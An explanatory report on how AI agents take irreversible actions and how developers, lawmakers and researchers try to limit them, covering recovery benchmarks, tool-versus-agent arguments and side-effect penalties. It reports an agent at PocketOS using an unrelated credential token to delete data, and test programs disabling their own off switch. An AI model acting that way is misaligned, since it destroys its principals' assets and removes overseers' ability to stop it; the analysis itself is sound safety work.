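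Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. They proposed keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent and checking new calls against it after a restore, but had not yet built it. A follow-up, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), measures how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint and includes a working fix.

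Even without a checkpoint, an agent can be unsure whether it has already acted. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small models carry out business tasks, then repeat each one with a fault in which the server completed a request but its confirmation never arrived. Without the fault, the models completed 84% of the tasks. With it, they recovered in only 47% of cases on tasks they could otherwise do. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of the trials that used this method.

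In the remedy that worked best, the agent attaches the same key to every attempt at a request so the server can recognize a repeat and ignore it, much like the numbered instructions of Gray's cash dispenser. On the three tasks whose servers supported such keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Most of the other servers ignored the keys, and the improvement over all 12 tasks could have been due to chance. How safely an agent can recover therefore depends heavily on the system it acts on, which the agent's developer may not control.

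Systems like these are unusual. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found some form of rollback in 27, about 6%. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own memory, so fewer still can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for such practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of systems in real use.

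### What developers and lawmakers expect

Model developers also try to build some caution into their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to take special care with potentially destructive actions, and says that stopping to ask a person is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. When waiting would cause significant problems, it suggests that Claude keep working in ways that are clear and reversible. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, asks its models to avoid side effects the user has not authorized, favor methods that are easy to reverse, and check with the user when in doubt.

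This guidance divides the work much as the gates do, but leaves the model to judge which actions are irreversible. That judgment failed at PocketOS, where the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The guidance doesn't rely on an outside check, so there is none if the model fails to follow it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their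 own safety rules.

Many of the actions described in earlier sections, such as merging code or buying shares, would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. Even where Article 14 applies, the power to reverse an output may not help much once a pipeline has acted on it. If a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, an overseer can change the decision in the company's records. But if the pipeline emailed the rejection a week earlier, the applicant may already have accepted another job.

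## Does irreversibility or automation make a pipeline a dangerous agent?

A company that removes the person who approves each action may only have made a tool faster, or it may have built an agent. People argued over this difference years before language models could run commands on company servers.

### Google Maps and the second instruction

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then summarizes the result for its user, as Google Maps does when it displays a route, while an agent's next instruction is "Execute Action A".

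Karnofsky was thinking of future systems far more intelligent than people. He doubted that anyone could specify the goals of such a system correctly, and he thought a tool would be much safer because it had no goal and a person chose what to do with its output. By his wording, every automated pipeline is an agent, even one that only sorts photographs into folders. But he accepted that programmers could drop some steps of human review, such as approving a plan to collect more data, once experience had shown that those steps worked.

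Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that most software already acts without asking. A computer does not request permission to reallocate its memory, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also doubted that displaying a plan made it safe. If a program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted, and would have to approve the order on trust.

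Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will remove human reviewers because they are slow. If a person takes half the time for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. If the person takes 99% of the time, removing them makes decisions up to a hundred times faster. The speedup from removing the person therefore grows as the software gets faster. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from.

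Others expect the same drift for different reasons. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the most efficient plan might recommend putting itself in charge, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers want.

These are mainly predictions about what people will build, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change. These predictions give a company reason to expect pressure to automate, but they don't show which automated actions are dangerous.

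### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no human in between.
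- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time.

Removing the reviewer increases only directness of impact. Reversibility isn't on Chan and colleagues' list, but the reach of a system's effects does influence how they apply it. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only what they are making. A robot of the same design that wasn't confined in this way might count as having agency.

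Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system that acts without review has more autonomy, which they grade from 0 to 5. Its effects on the world fall under efficacy, which combines how much the system can change with how consequential its surroundings are. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

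Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for efficacy has three kinds of environment. In a simulated environment, someone can often reset the system. In a mediated one, people carry out the system's outputs. In a physical one, the system handles objects itself, and the consequences may be irreversible. A cloud account doesn't fit any of these well, because software can delete a volume without a human intermediary or any contact with physical objects, and the loss can be just as permanent. They offer the scale as a rough guide and suggest reversibility as a possible further dimension.

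They also add a requirement that is not clear in Karnofsky's wording: "An entity that does not pursue a goal is not an agent". On this view, connecting a format checker to a delete command does not by itself create an agent.

### Two claims and their premises

The claim that automation matters is about what kind of system a pipeline is:

1. A system that selects actions is an agent if those actions happen without anyone else deciding on them.
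2. An adviser also selects actions, but a person decides whether each one happens.
3. An automated pipeline carries out the adviser's selections without that person.

If all three premises are true, automation alone turns an adviser into an agent. Karnofsky's definition supports the first premise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would reject that premise for a system with no goal, and Chan and colleagues would say only that the adviser had become more agentic.

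The claim that irreversibility matters is about harm:

1. A wrong action is dangerous only if it does lasting harm.
2. If somebody can reverse an action, its harm does not last.
3. Automation changes who decides on an action, but not whether anyone can reverse it.

A pipeline that takes only reversible actions may still be dangerous, because someone who can reverse an action may not do so in time, and harm done before the reversal may last. This makes the middle premise the weak point in the argument that a pipeline is dangerous only if it can take irreversible actions.

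A person could accept both claims, and would then regard a photo-sorting pipeline as a harmless agent. The claims conflict only if "agent" is defined as something dangerous.

### The cases on a grid

Earlier cases cover all four combinations of who decided and whether anyone could undo the result. Here "reversible" includes actions that someone could offset at a cost.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
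|---|---|---|
| A person decided | A programmer reads and merges an AI agent's code change | A Railway customer deletes the wrong volume on 13 April |
| Software acted alone | CrowdStrike's faulty update; Knight Capital's mistaken orders | The AI Village's emails; Lobstar Wilde's token transfer |

The CrowdStrike and Knight incidents involved no AI, and there is no sign of any in the 13 April deletion. The PocketOS deletion is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible, because Railway had documented it as permanent and then restored the data two days later.

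Neither irreversibility nor automation is necessary for an action to be dangerous, and the two together are not sufficient. Automatic but reversible actions caused the largest losses in the grid. One person deleted the wrong volume manually, and Railway offered that customer no way to recover the data. The emails were both automatic and irreversible, but each one took only a few minutes of its reader's time.

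These cases are notable failures rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how often each combination causes harm. They are enough to disprove a rule that harm occurs only with particular combinations.

### The same call from a person and from an agent

The best evidence that irreversibility matters is the pair of Railway deletions, in which a customer and an agent made the same API call. A 48-hour soft delete could have helped in both cases, whereas requiring a human to make the call would not have helped the customer.

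How often each kind of caller makes such a mistake is a separate matter, and two incidents can't answer it.

There is also an economic reason to treat irreversible actions differently. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on Dixit and Pindyck (1994), who compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Committing gives up the chance to wait and learn more, so it should have to meet a higher standard.

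For example, an agent is deciding whether to delete an old volume. Deletion would save $50 in storage charges, but the volume has a 1% chance of holding records worth $4,000.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Delete now, with no way back | $50 − 0.01 × $4,000 = $10 |
| Ask the owner, wait a day at a cost of $2, delete only if the records are not needed | 0.99 × $48 = $47.52 |
| Delete now, with a $5 restore if the owner objects | 0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $5 = $49.45 |

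Deleting the volume immediately is worthwhile on average, but asking the owner first is worth almost five times as much. Asking has no advantage if the owner can easily restore the volume. *Metis AI* concludes that systems built to maximize expected value will commit too early. The example suggests a narrower fault, which is leaving asking out of the options, since such a system would ask if it considered asking.

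The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom *Metis AI* also cites, argued that irreversible catastrophes deserve disproportionate weight. That advice suits DNA that can reproduce, for which an average dollar value means little. It would be excessive for a meeting reminder, which is just as irreversible. Many of the 0.8% of agents' calls that Anthropic's study classified as irreversible may be similarly harmless.

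### Reversible steps that add up

A sequence of actions can be irreversible even if each action was reversible when the agent took it. Suppose a company keeps 30 nightly backups of its price database, and an agent has permission to change the backup settings and edit prices.

| Time | What happens | Can someone still undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | To save money, the agent changes the number of backups kept from 30 to 1 | Yes, by changing the setting back before the nightly job runs |
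| Monday 15:00 | The agent overwrites 5,000 prices with wrong ones | Yes, from Monday morning's backup |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly job saves the wrong prices and deletes every older backup | No |
| Tuesday 09:00 | An employee notices the prices | No |

The nightly job, an old program running as usual, took the irreversible action, and the agent took none. A gate that checked the agent's two calls separately would have let both through. Scoring the pair by its weakest step, as Kang and colleagues do in POLAR, would not have helped unless the curator had recorded that restoring prices depends on the backup setting.

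*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes another way for steps to combine, in which an agent makes an unchecked assumption early and each later step builds on it. An early irreversible action also limits which corrections remain possible. In the price example, by contrast, two correctable actions came first, and the point of no return came eleven hours after the second.

A large number of actions can have the same effect. Knight's software bought or sold about 100 shares per fill, and the average fill cost the firm about $115. Knight could have offset any one fill without anyone noticing, but it could not offset 4 million of them so cheaply.

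An agent can therefore damage a company's ability to undo changes. At Railway, a single call removed both a customer's data and the customer's means of restoring it. An assessment of reversibility made before the agent starts is reliable only if the agent cannot reach the backups, the settings that control them or the accounts of the people who would restore the data.

### Measuring what an agent can no longer reach

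Researchers met a version of this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A program rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019, subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*

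Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, such as the state it would be in if the program had done nothing, and β sets how much side effects count. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

The simplest choice for *d* is *unreachability*. In its basic form, it is 0 if the program can still return to the baseline and 1 if it can't. But one irreversible act brings the penalty to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

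*Relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states of the world the program has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *y*) − *R*(now; *y*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *y*. *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the program can get from state *x* to state *y* and 0 if it can't. A state adds to the penalty only if the program could have reached it from the baseline and can no longer do so. In another version, *R* shrinks with the number of steps needed, so reversible changes also add to the penalty.

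Three volumes without backups can be in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, since each is either intact or gone. All 8 states are reachable while all three volumes are intact.

| Volumes deleted | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

Now suppose that the task requires deleting one volume, that each extra deletion earns 1 point for freeing space, and that β is 10, with the penalty applied once at the end. Under unreachability, the first deletion already incurs the full penalty of 10, so the program gains 2 points by also deleting the other two volumes. Under relative reachability, those two deletions would raise the penalty from 5 to 8.75. That increase of 3.75 is more than the 2 points they would earn, so the program stops after the first deletion.

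The improvement is limited because each deletion halves the number of remaining states, so later deletions add less and less to the penalty. With ten volumes, the nine extra deletions would gain 9 points and lose about 5, so the program would delete everything. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might correct this.

In one of the small simulated grid worlds used to test the idea, the program had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. Neither push was exactly reversible, because the program ended up on the other side of the box. The program took the shortcut with unreachability and the longer route with relative reachability.

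The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and eating the sushi was irreversible. When the relative reachability penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the program took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. A cloud agent with a similar penalty might stop customers from deleting their own files. The problem went away when the baseline was instead what would have happened if the program had done nothing.

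An action can also cause harm after a delay. A volume in soft delete is intact now but will be lost if nobody acts, like a vase on a conveyor belt that ends in a drop. Krakovna and colleagues handle such cases by comparing how the world would develop with and without the program's last action, assuming the program does nothing afterwards.

### When gaining power counts as a side effect

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Where relative reachability asks which states the program can still get to, *attainable utility preservation* asks how well the program could still do at a range of other goals. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the penalty is:

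*d* = (1/*M*) × Σ |*V*(baseline) − *V*(now)|

The sum runs over *M* auxiliary goals, and *V* is the best score the program could get on each goal from the given state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious, effective behavior even when the goals were randomly generated.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. If an agent finds a token for a whole cloud account, its best possible scores on three auxiliary goals might change from 4, 5 and 6 to 7, 9 and 6. Attainable utility preservation would then give a penalty of (3 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.3. A measure that counts only losses would give 0, because nothing has become harder to do.

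This matters for the PocketOS agent, which found such a token in a file unrelated to its task. Reading the file changed nothing, so Waghmare and Sufi would presumably put that step in R0 (no effect). The step was also easy to reverse in the sense used by *Revisable by Design*, because an operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point. Yet the deletion depended on the agent reading that file. Waghmare and Sufi say their classes don't replace authorization checks, and this step shows why a company needs both.

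Krakovna and colleagues found a similar difference when a program could disable its own off switch. With the do-nothing baseline, versions that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while versions that penalized any change did not. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

Nobody could list every state of a real company's systems, and Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond simple grids. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. For now, the measures are more useful to a company as a way to think about permissions than as something to calculate.

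### An approver who does not look

The grid treats review as something a company either has or lacks, but a reviewer may click "approve" without reading. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, and a careful reader spots 80% of the errors. A reviewer who reads every proposal stops 16 mistakes, and one who reads a tenth of them stops one or two. If the reviewer reads none, the harm is the same as with an automated pipeline, except that the clicks add a delay during which someone else might notice.

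Gwern expects checking to decline as people use and trust a system more, and cites signs that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of US military drones into rubber stamps. A reviewer can also make results worse. Gwern writes that in chess matches that paired people with programs, losses came increasingly from human mistakes after about 2007, including clicking on the wrong move.

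Anthropic found some evidence of this change among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

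Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for approval when an action is slow or someone can undo it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A company that lets its reviewers monitor actions instead of approving them therefore depends more on reversibility, even though a person is still watching.

### What choosing its own steps adds

Knight's software was dangerous because it was fast and had access to the market, even though it was not much of an agent. Its extra trades served no objective, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably not call it an agent at all.

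The PocketOS agent was closer to what Chan and colleagues describe, since its user did not specify each step of the task. A fixed script would probably have stopped with an error when the credentials did not match, but the agent looked for a way around the problem. Because it could choose its own steps, it could take an irreversible action that the task didn't need.

The added risk can be written as a product of three rates. With invented figures, suppose that 1% of tasks meet an obstacle, that the agent looks for a way around one obstacle in ten, and that 5% of those attempts include a destructive call:

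0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005

At one destructive call in 20,000 tasks, a company that runs 100 tasks a day would expect one about every 200 days. For a script that always stops at an obstacle, the middle rate is zero, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the script. Nobody can confirm the rate this way for an agent, because its next step depends on what it finds. None of the works discussed here measures these rates.

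An agent can also be safer than a script because it chooses its own steps. A script with the wrong volume name will delete that volume every time it runs, while an agent may notice that the volume is in use and ask before deleting it. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not have asked at the right moments.

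A company that doesn't know these rates can still reduce the last one to zero for its volumes by keeping every token that can delete those volumes out of the agent's reach, including tokens in files unrelated to the task.
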